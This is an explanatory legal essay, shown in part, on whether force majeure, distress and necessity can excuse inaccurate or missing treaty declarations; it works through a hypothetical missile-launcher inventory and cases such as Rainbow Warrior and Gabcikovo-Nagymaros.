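# Force majeure, distress and necessity as excuses for inaccurate treaty declarations

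## Treaty declarations and the three excuses

Many treaties oblige their parties to declare formally what they hold, where it is and in what quantity. Arms control treaties require declarations of weapons, agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency require declarations of nuclear material, and some current proposals would add AI chips. The other parties rely on these figures to plan inspections and decide how far to restrain themselves, so a missing or wrong declaration is serious. When a war, a fire or a cyberattack is the reason for one, international law deals with the case mainly through three general excuses: force majeure, distress and necessity.

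Suppose a treaty requires each party to declare, by 31 March every year, how many missile launchers it has and at which bases. On 10 March a fire destroys the ministry building that housed one party's registers. Its 412 launchers, at twelve bases, are unharmed.

The declaration can now go wrong in several ways. The state may file nothing, or miss the deadline and file in June. It may file on time for nine bases but omit the other three. An official may take the figure 380 from an old backup, believe it, and sign. Or officials may know that the figure is 412 and file 380 anyway, using the fire as cover. The fire largely explains the three missing bases, but it does not explain a deliberately false figure.

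What the state has lost also matters. In this case it lost the records but still has the launchers, which it can count again. If an explosion had destroyed the launchers but not the records, the state would know exactly what it used to have, but might struggle to prove that the wreckage accounts for all of it. If rebels had seized three of the bases, the launchers and records there might both be intact, but no official could reach them.

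### Whether there is a breach

In such a case, lawyers ask first whether the state breached its obligation, then whether anything excuses the breach, and then what the state still owes. The general rules for each step are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission, a UN body of legal experts, spent 45 years on them. The Articles are not a treaty and formally bind nobody, but Paddeu and Tams (2022), in *Encoding the law of State responsibility with courage and resolve*, describe them as the framework in which international lawyers now think about responsibility. They count 13 decisions since 2001 in which the International Court of Justice cited the Articles.

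Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches its international obligations. Omissions count as conduct, so failing to submit a declaration on 31 March is enough. The other parties need not show damage or an intention to deceive unless the treaty requires it. The Commission gave the example of a treaty that obliges states to enact a uniform law. A state that fails to enact it is in breach whether or not another party can show a loss. Under Article 3, a state cannot rely on its own legislation as a defence, such as a secrecy statute that forbids officials to release the figures.

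Whether an inaccurate declaration breaches the treaty depends largely on the wording of the declaration clause. If the clause calls for the number of launchers, declaring 380 is a breach even if the official signed honestly. If it calls for the number "to the best of the party's knowledge", an honest declaration may comply, in which case the state needs no excuse. The Commission left each treaty to determine whether a breach depends on fault, with no presumption either way. It also kept the elements of an obligation separate from the excuses for not meeting it.

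The duty to file can be strict. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated the duty to prepare, communicate and maintain national climate plans under the Paris Agreement as an obligation of result, so a state must actually file a plan, not just try to produce one. In comments carried by DevelopmentAid (2026), Professor Voigt welcomed this reading, which contradicts many states' claim that filing was voluntary, and regretted that more than 170 states had not yet filed that year. Because a climate plan is a promise, whereas an inventory reports facts, the comparison helps establish whether and when a state must file, but is much less helpful on how accurate the figures must be.

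A missing declaration is probably also a continuing breach. Under Article 14, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), such a breach lasts as long as the state's conduct does not conform to the obligation. A state that files late would therefore be in breach from the deadline until it files, unless its delay is excused for that whole period.

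### Force majeure

The Articles list six "circumstances precluding wrongfulness", which excuse conduct that would otherwise breach an obligation. Consent, self-defence and countermeasures depend on what another state has agreed to or done, and have little to do with a declaration that is inaccurate because registers burned. That leaves force majeure, distress and necessity as possible excuses.

A state that pleads one of these excuses has to prove it. The Articles contain no rules of evidence, but the Commission explained in its commentary that the complaining state must in principle establish responsibility, and that the burden passes to the other state once its conduct conflicts with an obligation and it pleads an excuse. The Commission's reason was that often only the state that failed to perform knows the facts that might excuse it. In the case of the fire, only the ministry knows what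 was in the building, whether anyone kept copies, and what the base commanders could have reported by telephone.

Article 23 defines force majeure as an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes performance materially impossible.

- An irresistible force is a constraint that the state could neither avoid nor oppose by its own means.
- An unforeseen event is one that the state did not foresee and that was not of an easily foreseeable kind. When the International Law Commission's drafting committee reported in July 1999, its chairman explained that this test is objective, so an official's sincere surprise proves little.
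- The event must be beyond the state's control. It need not come from abroad: the committee struck out the word "external" for that reason.
- The event must cause the impossibility. A fire that destroyed the registers of one base does not excuse silence about eleven others.

Force majeure can rest on either an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, which helps the state in the example. Archive fires are foreseeable, but a particular fire may have been impossible to stop.

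Most force majeure pleas fail on the requirement of material impossibility. The Commission accepted that this can result from natural events such as earthquakes and floods, or from human action, such as an insurrection that takes part of a state's territory or the devastation of an area by a foreign army. In one arbitration, the tribunal relied on force majeure to reject a French company's claim for the restoration of its lighthouse, which Greece had requisitioned in 1915 and enemy action had then destroyed. But the excuse does not cover performance that has only become harder, for instance through a political or economic crisis, and tribunals have enforced that limit. In the three weeks between the fire and the deadline, the state could send officers to twelve bases to count 412 large vehicles, although this would be inconvenient and perhaps expensive. The conclusion could differ for tens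 of thousands of small items in sealed bunkers, because the test under Article 23 is whether performance was materially impossible "in the circumstances".

Even a real impossibility is no excuse if it is due, alone or together with other factors, to the state's own conduct. That conduct need not be unlawful, and the International Law Commission's drafting committee deleted the word "wrongful" to make this clear. It must, however, be a substantial cause. The Commission left the excuse open to a state that contributed unwittingly, through something done in good faith that looks mistaken only in hindsight, but not to a state whose neglect or default brought the situation about. A ministry that kept its only register in one old building falls somewhere between these two cases. The Articles do not specify how careful an archivist must be, and a tribunal would probably look at what copies the treaty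 and ordinary practice required.

The plea also fails if the state had assumed the risk. If the treaty obliges each party to keep a duplicate register at a second site, the state has undertaken to prevent this loss. The Commission added that the assumption of risk must be unequivocal and made towards those to whom the state owes the obligation. A general promise to keep good records would hardly qualify.

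### Distress and necessity

Distress, in Article 24, applies when a person acting for the state has no other reasonable way of saving their own life or the lives of people in their care. The typical case is a pilot or ship's captain who crosses a border in a storm. The word "reasonable" allows some flexibility, because people in such situations must decide quickly. Distress is no excuse if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, or if the act is likely to create a comparable or greater peril. As an example of such a peril, the Commission mentioned a nuclear submarine with a serious breakdown that might contaminate the port where it seeks refuge.

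In the launcher case, distress might protect a base commander who abandons a count by ordering the counting team out of a burning depot, but it does not excuse the ministry's silence the following week. The Commission wrote that a vessel entering a port in distress must still notify the authorities of its arrival and give them relevant information about the voyage, the passengers and the cargo. It cited a Canadian decision of 1935, *Cashin and Lewis v. The King*, for the duty to report. This passage separates the emergency act from the duty to tell others about it, and it is the closest the Commission's commentary on the three excuses comes to the problem of declarations.

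Necessity is the broadest of the three excuses and the hardest to establish. The state could perform but chooses not to, because performance would sacrifice something more important. Article 25 therefore bars a state from invoking necessity unless the breach is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states entitled to performance, or of the international community as a whole.

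Suppose the state is at war by 31 March and fears that an enemy will use the declared locations to aim missiles at its launchers. The survival of its deterrent is plausibly an essential interest, but the peril must be objectively established, and the state is not the sole judge of it. An inaccurate declaration must also be the only way to protect that interest. This test is severe because the Commission excluded necessity whenever other lawful means exist, even if they cost more or are less convenient. Those means include cooperation with other states or through an international organisation. The state could ask the treaty's secretariat to hold the locations under seal, or declare the total number of launchers and withhold their sites. The condition about the other parties' interests is no easier to meet, because they joined the treaty to learn about these launchers and may need that knowledge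 most when war has broken out.

Two further exclusions apply "in any case". A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation rules it out, expressly or by implication. The Commission had in mind treaties meant to operate in abnormal situations of peril. A party could argue that arms declarations are of that kind, though the argument will not fit every declaration clause. A state also cannot plead necessity if it has contributed to the situation. This wording is deliberately stricter than the equivalent in Articles 23 and 24, although an incidental contribution does not bar the plea.

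Under Article 26, none of these excuses applies to the breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules, such as the bans on genocide and torture, that no state may depart from.

### What the state still owes

An excuse suspends the consequences of a breach but leaves the obligation in place. Under Article 27, the state must perform again when the circumstance ends, and must perform in part as conditions ease. If officers have recounted nine bases by 20 April while rebels still hold the other three, the state must then submit a declaration for the nine without waiting to complete the file.

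Article 27 also leaves open compensation for material loss, even where the excuse succeeds. The Commission was concerned that a state might otherwise shift the cost of protecting itself onto an innocent one. Another party might, for example, have paid for extra surveillance flights because the declaration never came. The Commission set no scale and left it to the state pleading the excuse to agree compensation with those affected. A state with no valid excuse must end the breach, make full reparation for the injury, and still file the declaration.

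These excuses are separate from the rules for getting out of a treaty, which are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 61 allows a party to terminate or withdraw from a treaty that has become impossible to perform, or to suspend it if the impossibility is temporary, but it covers only the "permanent disappearance or destruction" of an object indispensable for carrying the treaty out. Article 62 concerns a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, and a state cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach of an obligation towards another party. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2587th meeting* (1999), James Crawford, the special rapporteur who led the last round of drafting, explained that an excuse operates more or less automatically, for the time being, on an obligation that continues to exist, while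 ending a treaty takes a decision by one of the parties.

The threshold for ending a treaty is also higher than the threshold for excusing non-performance. At the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention, states considered extending Article 61 to serious financial difficulties but declined, though they recognised that such difficulties might excuse non-performance. A burned register falls far short of the threshold for ending a treaty, because clerks can compile another. Even the destruction of every launcher would not clearly meet it, because the state could still fulfil its duty to declare by reporting that it has none.

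Under Article 55, states can also agree on special rules that displace the general ones, and the Commission noted that a treaty might bar a party from relying on force majeure or necessity. A treaty provision that overlaps with the general rules displaces them only if there is an actual inconsistency or a discernible intention that one provision should exclude the other. The 2025 climate opinion is a recent application. The Cambridge International Law Journal reports the Court's holding that two articles of the Paris Agreement, on loss and damage and on compliance, do not displace the general rules on responsibility. A declaration treaty that does not mention fires or wars therefore most likely leaves Articles 23 to 27 in force.

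### Declaring "unknown"

The main difficulty for a state that pleads an emergency over an inaccurate declaration is that, even when it cannot count what it must declare, it can nearly always say so. This follows from the wording of Article 23, under which force majeure excuses only what the event made impossible. If a fire burns a state's registers on 10 March, the state cannot consult them for a while, but it can still send a letter on 31 March that reports the fire, gives last year's figure, and says that a recount will take until May.

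States that suffer other kinds of loss can also make a partial declaration. If an explosion destroys a state's launchers, the state can declare what it had, the date of the explosion and how much wreckage it has identified. A state that has lost access to three bases can declare the last confirmed figure for each, with its date, and mark the present figure as unknown. Only a government that cannot communicate at all, because its capital is occupied or its ministries are scattered, has a claim to be excused from declaring anything, and only until it regains some means of communication.

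A state that sends a letter declaring a figure "unknown" still breaches its duty to give a number, and it needs an excuse for that breach. But the letter limits the breach to what was really impossible, which force majeure can cover. Force majeure fits gaps in a declaration well. It fits a delay for as long as an energetic recount would take. It fits total silence badly, because the state could still have sent the letter.

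The three excuses fit a knowingly false number worst. If officials know the figure is 412, no outside event such as a fire prevents them from declaring it or compels them to write 380. The state can only try necessity, and it must then explain why lying was the only way to protect its interest when it could have openly withheld the figure. A false figure also does more harm to the other side than a blank, because a plausible number tends to prevent the questions, and perhaps the inspection, that a blank would prompt.

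A state with launchers to hide could misuse the option to declare a number "unknown", but the rules already described limit this risk. The state must prove both the event and that counting was impossible, and it must give a number as soon as counting is possible again. The excuse becomes less credible if the number stays "unknown" for years while the bases are accessible.

The case is harder when a state does not know that its records are wrong. Suppose the backup was corrupted without leaving a trace, and the official restores it, reads 380 and signs in good faith. Advising the official to write "unknown" would not help, because nothing on the screen suggests any doubt. In the International Law Commission's 1999 debate, Crawford discussed a close parallel, an aircraft that strays into foreign territory because of an unforeseen error in its navigation system. He cautiously treated it as a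 case that the drafting of the force majeure article could accommodate. The pilot chose every turn but could not have chosen correctly with the instruments available. The official with the corrupted file can likewise argue that an unforeseen event beyond the state's control made a true declaration impossible in the circumstances.

The argument has some force, but less than it first appears. Good faith alone is not enough, since the Commission dropped earlier wording that would have excused a state for not knowing its conduct was wrongful. A ministry also has more ways to check its figures than a pilot in cloud has to check a position. It can count the launchers, which are still at their bases, and it can use last year's declaration, which the other parties also hold, to see whether the total has fallen by 32 with no record of scrapping or sale. An official who restored the file after a fire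 at least knows that it is a restored copy, and can declare "380, from a restored copy, not yet checked against the bases". A state that skips these steps comes close to the neglect that Article 23 does not excuse.

The case for force majeure is strongest when the state had no reason to suspect an error and no practical way to check. For example, an intruder might have made small changes to the live database months earlier, and the items might have been somewhere nobody could reach before the deadline. On those facts, a tribunal could fairly find force majeure even though the declared figure was false. The excuse would last only until the state discovered the error or could count the items, and the state would then have to correct the declaration.

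## The Rainbow Warrior case: force majeure and distress

The leading decision on how long an excuse lasts, and what a state must do once it ends, is a 1990 arbitration between New Zealand and France over two French agents on a Pacific island. On 10 July 1985, agents of the French foreign intelligence service sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a ship of the environmental group Greenpeace, in Auckland Harbour. Fernando Pereira, a Dutch citizen, drowned. New Zealand police arrested two of the agents, Major Alain Mafart and Captain Dominique Prieur, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received ten-year sentences.

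France wanted the two agents back because they had acted under orders. New Zealand would agree to transfer them only if they remained in custody. The two governments asked the UN Secretary-General for a binding ruling, and in July 1986 they wrote its terms into agreements. The award in the United Nations' *Case concerning the difference between New Zealand and France* (1990) reproduces them. France apologised and paid 7 million US dollars. New Zealand handed over the agents, who were to spend at least three years at a French military base on Hao, an atoll in French Polynesia, and could not leave "for any reason" unless both governments consented. France had to report on their situation to New Zealand and the Secretary-General every three months, and an agreed third party could visit the base. New Zealand gave up custody in return for a promise, regular reports and a means of checking them,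 which is roughly the bargain in a declaration treaty.

### The two removals

In December 1987 a French army doctor examined Mafart, who had stabbing abdominal pains, and recommended an emergency return to mainland France on the military aircraft leaving Hao that Sunday. France asked for New Zealand's consent on Saturday morning, Wellington time. About four hours later New Zealand asked to fly a military doctor to Hao. About sixteen hours after that France refused, saying the base was closed to foreign aircraft for national security reasons. New Zealand then offered to send the doctor through Tahiti, with France providing transport for the last leg. France replied that this could take days, called the situation force majeure, and flew Mafart to Paris.

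R. S. Croxson, a doctor acting for New Zealand, examined Mafart on the day he landed and found that he was not malingering and needed tests that Hao could not provide. But Croxson thought it "highly arguable" whether Mafart had needed an emergency evacuation or only a planned one. At the end of December, the French foreign ministry wrote that Mafart would of course return when his health permitted. In late January 1988, however, his French doctor declared him indefinitely unfit for overseas service. Croxson examined Mafart again with a specialist and reported on 12 February that Mafart could return to Hao at once. France kept him in Paris, where he entered the War College in September and became a lieutenant colonel in October.

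On 3 May 1988, France told New Zealand that Prieur, almost 39, was six weeks pregnant with her first child and that Hao lacked the facilities she needed. New Zealand arranged to send an obstetrician and France agreed, but an airline strike delayed the journey. On 5 May, France added that her father was dying of cancer, and said that either the doctor must set out within three or four hours or Prieur must leave for Paris immediately. France was now willing to let a New Zealand aircraft land at Hao, but New Zealand could not get one ready in time. New Zealand also did not accept her father's illness as a reason for her to leave. Prieur flew out that night. Her father died on 16 May. She gave birth in December, and France did not send her back to Hao.

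New Zealand alleged three breaches for each agent: France had not sought consent in good faith, had removed the agent without consent, and had failed to return the agent. France acknowledged that it had acted without consent, so the case depended largely on whether its excuses were valid. By the time the hearings opened in October 1989, the three years were already over.

### Why force majeure failed

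France argued that force majeure excused both the removals and its failure to send the officers back. The tribunal applied the International Law Commission's draft Article 31, the forerunner of Article 23, and rejected the plea with little discussion. It held that the test is "absolute and material impossibility", which is not met when performance has only become harder or more burdensome. It relied on the Commission's 1979 explanation that the state "must not have had any option". The tribunal's reasoning is in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012).

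France chose the flight and its timing, and it chose to refuse the New Zealand doctor. The argument about the runway at Hao is the most instructive for declarations. France said it was absolutely impossible for a foreign aircraft to land there. New Zealand answered that a United States military aircraft had landed there before, and that a few months later, in Prieur's case, France had offered to admit a New Zealand one. The obstacle was a French rule, which France could waive. When a government says that inspectors cannot enter a store, or that its ministry cannot release a figure, the obstacle is often also a rule of its own that it could waive.

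A tribunal made the same distinction in 1991, in a dispute between a Libyan state investment company and Burundi. Burundi had expelled the Libyan managers of a joint holding company and barred the Libyan shareholder from any activity in the country. It then argued that it had become objectively impossible for the shareholder to continue taking part in the management. The tribunal rejected the plea because Burundi's own unilateral decision had caused the impossibility.

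### Distress and the duty to restore compliance

France's plea of distress did better. The tribunal accepted unanimously that distress could in principle cover a medical emergency on land. As the United Nations volume records, it required France to show three things:

- The circumstances were very exceptional and extremely urgent, and involved medical or other elementary considerations. The other party must also have recognised them promptly afterwards, unless the evidence clearly demonstrated them.
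- France restored the original situation as soon as the emergency was over.
- France made a good-faith effort to obtain New Zealand's consent under the 1986 agreement.

A majority of the tribunal accepted that distress could excuse Mafart's removal. The Commission later summarized the danger to him as real and possibly imminent, though perhaps not life-threatening, and noted that New Zealand's own doctor did not deny it. But distress did not excuse France's failure to return him once the reasons for the removal had disappeared. France lost on both Prieur's removal and its failure to return her. Her life and her child's were never in danger, excellent medical facilities existed nearby, and her wish to see her dying father did not justify emergency action.

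The tribunal therefore treated Mafart's flight and his stay as separate acts and excused only the flight. France had defended the stay partly by citing military rules on fitness for overseas service. New Zealand replied that a state cannot rely on its internal law to escape a treaty, and that it was asking for Mafart to be present on an island, not to perform active service.

A declaration that a state leaves uncorrected can be analysed in the same way. Suppose a tribunal accepts that the state whose registers burned on 10 March could produce no better figure than 380 launchers by the deadline. On 20 May the state's officers finish a recount and reach 412. From that day the state, like France once Mafart was fit to travel, no longer has the excuse it had before, and its continued silence is a breach even if the original filing was not. A ministry rule that figures may change only in the next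 annual return would not help, because that is internal law too. Article 27 leads to the same result, but in the award a tribunal found a breach on this ground after excusing the original act.

Two features of the case do not apply neatly to inaccurate declarations. New Zealand always knew that Mafart was in Paris and could protest, whereas the other parties to a declaration treaty may not know that 380 is wrong, so the breach can continue unnoticed until the declaring state discloses the error. The condition about consent also came from an agreement that expressly allowed departures by consent. Few declaration clauses are likely to include such a provision, and the nearest equivalent is to ask the other parties or the treaty's secretariat, before the deadline, for more time.

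The parties may also disagree about when an emergency ended. In early 1988 a French professor thought Mafart was unfit to return indefinitely, while two doctors acting for New Zealand thought he was fit. Both sides at least had medical evidence, because France had given New Zealand's doctors access to the patient and his records. New Zealand argued that seeking consent in good faith meant giving full information promptly, not obstructing attempts to verify it, and leaving time for an informed decision. A state that pleads a burned archive would be wise to do the same and let the other parties see the building and the progress of the recount.

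The general law requires less than this. In June 1999, James Crawford proposed an article to the International Law Commission that would have required a state invoking an excuse at least to inform the other state. Because the excuses take effect without notice, he proposed requiring notice only where a state could give it. The drafting committee postponed the proposal until the Commission had dealt with countermeasures and dispute settlement, and the chapter on excuses in the 2001 Articles contains no such duty. A state that stays silent about a real emergency does not automatically lose its excuse, but it will find the emergency harder to prove, and its silence may be a separate breach if the treaty requires notice.

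The Commission defined distress more narrowly than the tribunal did. The tribunal relied on a 1979 commentary under which distress could protect a person's physical integrity as well as life. In 2001 the Commission noted that the tribunal had apparently accepted a serious health risk as sufficient, but it limited Article 24 to threats to life because it saw no obvious place to set a lower threshold. Under the present wording, France might have lost on Mafart's removal as well.

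### Debts, unrest and rebels

Other tribunals have kept force majeure just as narrow. In the *Russian Indemnity* award of 1912, the Ottoman Empire blamed its desperate finances for its delay in paying a debt to Russian claimants. The tribunal agreed that a state could plead force majeure in international law, but thought it a "manifest exaggeration" to suggest that paying or borrowing the relatively small sum of 6 million francs would have endangered the empire's existence. For the plea to succeed, compliance would have had to be "self-destructive". The Commission later remarked that the plea was closer to necessity, though the Ottoman government had called it force majeure.

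The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court, reasoned similarly in its 1929 *Serbian Loans* judgment, on the repayment of Serbian bonds, and in its *Brazilian Loans* judgment. It acknowledged force majeure as a general principle of law but rejected the plea on the facts. These cases defeat the argument that a recount is too expensive. But they all concern money, which limits their relevance to declarations, because a state can usually borrow to pay a debt but cannot restore a destroyed register by borrowing.

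*Autopista v. Venezuela* (2003) is closer to the situations that produce inaccurate declarations. Venezuela had promised a motorway company that it would raise tolls. It did not, and pleaded force majeure, citing the civil unrest of 1997. The tribunal accepted that force majeure could excuse non-performance under both Venezuelan and international law, and was not satisfied that international law imposed a different standard that would displace the national one. The plea failed because the unrest was foreseeable. By the same reasoning, a government that joins a declaration treaty during an insurgency would find it hard to argue that the later loss of a depot was unforeseeable.

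Such a government would have to plead the alternative in Article 23, an irresistible force. Most other governments might have to do the same if tribunals read foreseeability broadly. In the International Law Commission's 1979 debate, recorded in French in *1572e séance* (1979), Commission member Sir Francis Vallat doubted that anything was truly unforeseeable. He observed that earthquakes, extreme weather and even the disappearance of a volcanic island can be predicted and have been. *Autopista* was a contract case under national law and does not remove irresistible force from Article 23, but it shows how readily a tribunal may turn to foreseeability when a state pleads public disorder.

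The United Nations volume, which covers decisions up to January 2010, lists four under Article 23: *Rainbow Warrior*, the Burundi award, *Autopista* and a 2007 award against Argentina. The plea failed in all four. The successful pleas that the volume mentions are older and concern physical events. They include the Greek lighthouse case and rulings by mixed claims commissions, which pairs of states set up to settle their citizens' claims. These commissions often refused to hold a state responsible for damage by rebels whose attack it could not have foreseen, as an American-British commission did in 1873 over a raid on the town of Saint Albans. For a state that suddenly loses three missile bases to rebels, these rulings are a better precedent than the debt cases, at least while it cannot reach the bases.

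### The dropped words "to know"

In every plea described so far, the state knew what it was doing. The harder case for declarations is an official who signs a false figure in good faith, which the Commission's earlier wording seemed to address. In 1979 the Commission was still discussing force majeure and "fortuitous event" as separate articles. It then merged them into draft Article 31, which excused a state if an irresistible force or an unforeseen external event made it materially impossible to comply "or to know that its conduct was not in conformity with that obligation". The 2001 text omits this clause about knowledge.

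Crawford gave the reasons in the International Law Commission's June 1999 debate. He said the reference to knowledge of wrongfulness was odd, confusing and subjective, because international law does not generally require a state to know that its conduct is wrongful. In the *Corfu Channel* case, for example, mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. Albania had to be on notice of the mines, but it did not have to know that failing to warn shipping was unlawful, because ignorance of the law is no excuse. Crawford also agreed with France that the Articles need not mention fortuitous events separately. A UN Secretariat study had found no case in which such an event deserved to excuse a state but fell outside force majeure, properly understood.

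The deleted words could refer to two kinds of mistake. An official may misunderstand the treaty, for instance by thinking that launchers under repair need not be declared, or may understand the treaty but be wrong about the number of launchers. Crawford's objection applies only to misunderstanding the treaty. His example of the stray aircraft with the faulty navigation system is the relevant one for a wrong number.

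The drafting committee did not settle the point. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2605th meeting* (1999) contains the explanation that the committee's chairman, Enrique Candioti, gave when he presented the new article in July 1999. He gave reasons for removing the word "external" but none for removing the words about knowledge. On a different article, about one state coercing another, he said that ignorance of the law was no excuse but ignorance of the facts would be material. This suggests that the committee had the distinction in mind, but it is weak evidence of what the committee intended for force majeure.

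The 2001 commentary is unclear on whether force majeure covers honest mistakes. It cites, as examples of the accepted principle, First World War cases in which airmen accidentally bombed neutral territory because of navigational errors. These look like honest mistakes of fact. But it also restricts the excuse to conduct that is involuntary or "involves no element of free choice". The 1979 commentary, as the *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal quoted it, had referred to "involuntary, or at least unintentional conduct". An honest but false declaration is unintentional, but it is much harder to call it involuntary, since nobody forces the official to make it.

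The excuse does not cover mistakes caused by carelessness. German airmen bombed the Swiss town of La Chaux-de-Fonds in 1915, and a French airman bombed Porrentruy in 1917. Both incidents were attributed to negligence, and the belligerents undertook to punish the offenders and pay for the damage. In 1906 a bullet from a French warship fatally wounded an American officer in a Chinese harbour. The United States accepted that the killing was an accident but still obtained reparation, because the French officers in charge of rifle practice had not taken proper precautions. An official who signs a figure without checking it is more like those officers than like a pilot whose compass is broken.

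Applying the two texts to four versions of the honest mistake shows how much the deletion changed. The results are inferences, since none of these decisions concerned a declaration.

| Honest mistake | 1979 draft | 2001 text |
|---|---|---|
| An official wrongly believes that the treaty exempts launchers under repair | No excuse: no outside event prevented the official from knowing the rule | No excuse: ignorance of the law |
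| An official copies 380 from a corrupted backup while all the launchers stand at accessible bases | No excuse: a count would have revealed the error | No excuse: a count was possible |
| A foreign intruder secretly alters the database, and nobody can reach the items before the deadline | Excused, unless the state contributed to the situation | Arguable, by analogy with the stray aircraft |
| A hidden fault in the ministry's own software alters the figures, and nobody can reach the items | Doubtful: the event had to be "external" | Arguable, unless neglect by the state caused the fault |

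The deletion mainly hurts a state whose database an intruder has altered. Under the draft, that state could have relied on the article's wording. Now it has to argue that declaring the true number was materially impossible "in the circumstances" because nobody could have known it. The other side can reply that nothing stopped the official from typing 412. Crawford's aircraft example is the best answer to that, but it comes from a debate, and he only assumed that the excuse would apply.

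In other respects the draft was stricter than the 2001 text. It denied the excuse to any state that had "contributed" to the impossibility, so a state whose ministry used weak passwords might have lost on that ground. Under the 2001 text, a minor contribution no longer bars the plea. The revision therefore made it harder to fit an honest but false declaration within the wording of the article, but easier to keep the excuse when the ministry's record-keeping was imperfect.

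### Hiding a site to protect its staff

An official may also know the truth and withhold it to save lives. Suppose rebels have shelled two of the state's twelve missile bases and killed soldiers there. A third base, with sixty staff, is within range of the rebels' guns, but they do not know where it is. The annual declaration goes to every party to the treaty, and one of those parties arms the rebels. The colonel who commands the third base prepares its entry in the declaration and leaves out the location.

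The colonel is well placed to plead distress. Candioti explained to the International Law Commission that the person who commits the act must be in distress, not the state, and the sixty staff are in the colonel's care. A foreign ministry official who made the same omission to protect soldiers in general would have a weaker case, because the Commission required a special relationship with the people in danger and assigned more general emergencies to necessity. Iran has made a security argument of this more general kind since the bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025.

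Crawford thought that a reasonable belief in the danger should be enough for a plea of distress, even if the belief later proved unfounded. The committee did not write this into the article and relied instead on the flexibility of the word "reasonable".

The plea may fail because it requires that the colonel had "no other reasonable way" of saving the staff. The state might evacuate the base, or the colonel's superiors might give the location to the treaty's secretariat in confidence. If neither is feasible in time, the entry can still list the base and its launchers, and explain that the location is withheld because the staff are in danger. Concealing the coordinates may protect the sixty people, but concealing the launchers too usually gives them no further protection, so distress would not cover that omission.

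Entering false coordinates is worse than marking the entry as withheld, because false coordinates can direct fire at another place. If the colonel enters a point thirty kilometres away and the rebels shell it, they may kill villagers who had nothing to do with the base. Article 24 does not excuse an act likely to create a comparable or greater peril, and a false location in inhabited country could easily create one.

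A state that is open about its emergency is also better placed to meet the *Rainbow Warrior* conditions. France at least told New Zealand that it wanted to move Mafart, and why. A state that conceals a base without telling the other parties gives them no chance to recognise the emergency or agree to a delay. Once the staff have left or the rebels have been driven out of range, the state must declare the base's location, just as France had to send Mafart back.

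Distress is the wrong plea for a danger that lasts for years, and repeating the plea makes it less credible. In 1946 United States military aircraft twice came under attack after entering Yugoslav airspace without permission, and the United States explained that they had been escaping extreme danger. Yugoslavia replied that such frequent violations could only be intentional, though it accepted that a real emergency or bad weather would be different. A state that omits the same base from its declaration every March to protect its staff can expect a similar answer.

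## The Danube dam and Argentine crisis cases: necessity

Force majeure does not excuse a government that hides a missile base because an enemy may bomb it, since the government is able to declare the base. Distress may not apply either, because the danger may last too long. That leaves necessity, which excuses a deliberate breach only under the strict conditions of Article 25. The leading judgment on those conditions is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997), about a system of dams on the Danube.

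### Hungary's plea of ecological necessity

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build the system together. A canal at Gabčíkovo, in Czechoslovakia, would feed a 720-megawatt power plant that would run mainly when electricity demand peaked. Hungary would build a dam downstream at Nagymaros to smooth out the resulting surges of water, and another upstream at Dunakiliti to hold the reservoir.

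In May 1989, when the Gabčíkovo dam was about 85 per cent complete, Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros. In July it stopped preparing to close the riverbed at Dunakiliti, and in October it abandoned Nagymaros. It later pleaded a "state of ecological necessity", predicting that groundwater levels would fall, that the plants and animals of the floodplain would die out, and that erosion below Nagymaros would damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

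The Court accepted that necessity is part of customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. But it held that a state must meet all the conditions together and is not the sole judge of whether it has done so. Both sides had agreed to apply the International Law Commission's draft article, the forerunner of Article 25. The Court readily accepted that the region's environment was an essential interest of Hungary. But it found that Hungary had not shown a grave and imminent peril, had other means of protecting that interest, and had helped bring about the situation it relied on.

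Hungary's own scientists weakened its claim of peril. In June 1989 the Hungarian Academy of Sciences called the risk unacceptable, but also said that it did not know enough about the consequences and could not be certain of any harm. The Court held that uncertainty, however serious, cannot by itself establish a peril. A state must show that the peril existed when it broke its obligation, and "mere apprehension" is not enough. A distant peril can still count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. The dangers from the reservoir were neither, because they depended on how intensively the operators would run the plant, and the two countries had not yet settled the operating rules. The Court therefore did not need to decide which country's scientific evidence was stronger.

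Hungary also had other ways to protect itself. It could have dumped gravel in the river below Nagymaros to replace what the current carried off, or treated river water for Budapest. The Court acknowledged that treatment would cost more but did not consider this decisive. The Dunakiliti dam upstream was on Hungarian territory, so Hungary could regulate much of the flow itself. The treaty allowed it to take extra water in return for a smaller share of the electricity. The two governments were also negotiating, and Czechoslovakia had offered to postpone the Nagymaros deadlines by 15 months so that Hungary could study the ecological questions.

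Finally, the Court held that even if Hungary had proved a state of necessity, it could not have relied on it, because it had helped to bring the situation about. Hungary had signed the treaty after many technical studies. It had asked for the work to be slowed down in 1983 and sped up in early 1989, and had then suspended it three months later.

If tribunals read this last holding broadly, necessity could never excuse withholding a location from a declaration. Every state that agrees to declare the coordinates of its missile bases knows that they would help an attacker, and a broad reading would treat that knowledge alone as contributing to the danger. It is more plausible to read the holding narrowly, as saying that Hungary lost because it had also pressed the project forward shortly before abandoning it. A state that has declared its bases faithfully for ten years and then comes under attack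 has done nothing similar.

Even if Hungary's plea of necessity had succeeded, the treaty would still have bound Hungary, which accepted that it would have had to compensate Czechoslovakia.

### Argentina's crisis before four tribunals

Unlike the danger in the Danube judgment, which might never have materialised, Argentina's economic crisis had plainly occurred, yet the tribunals that heard claims over it still disagreed about necessity.

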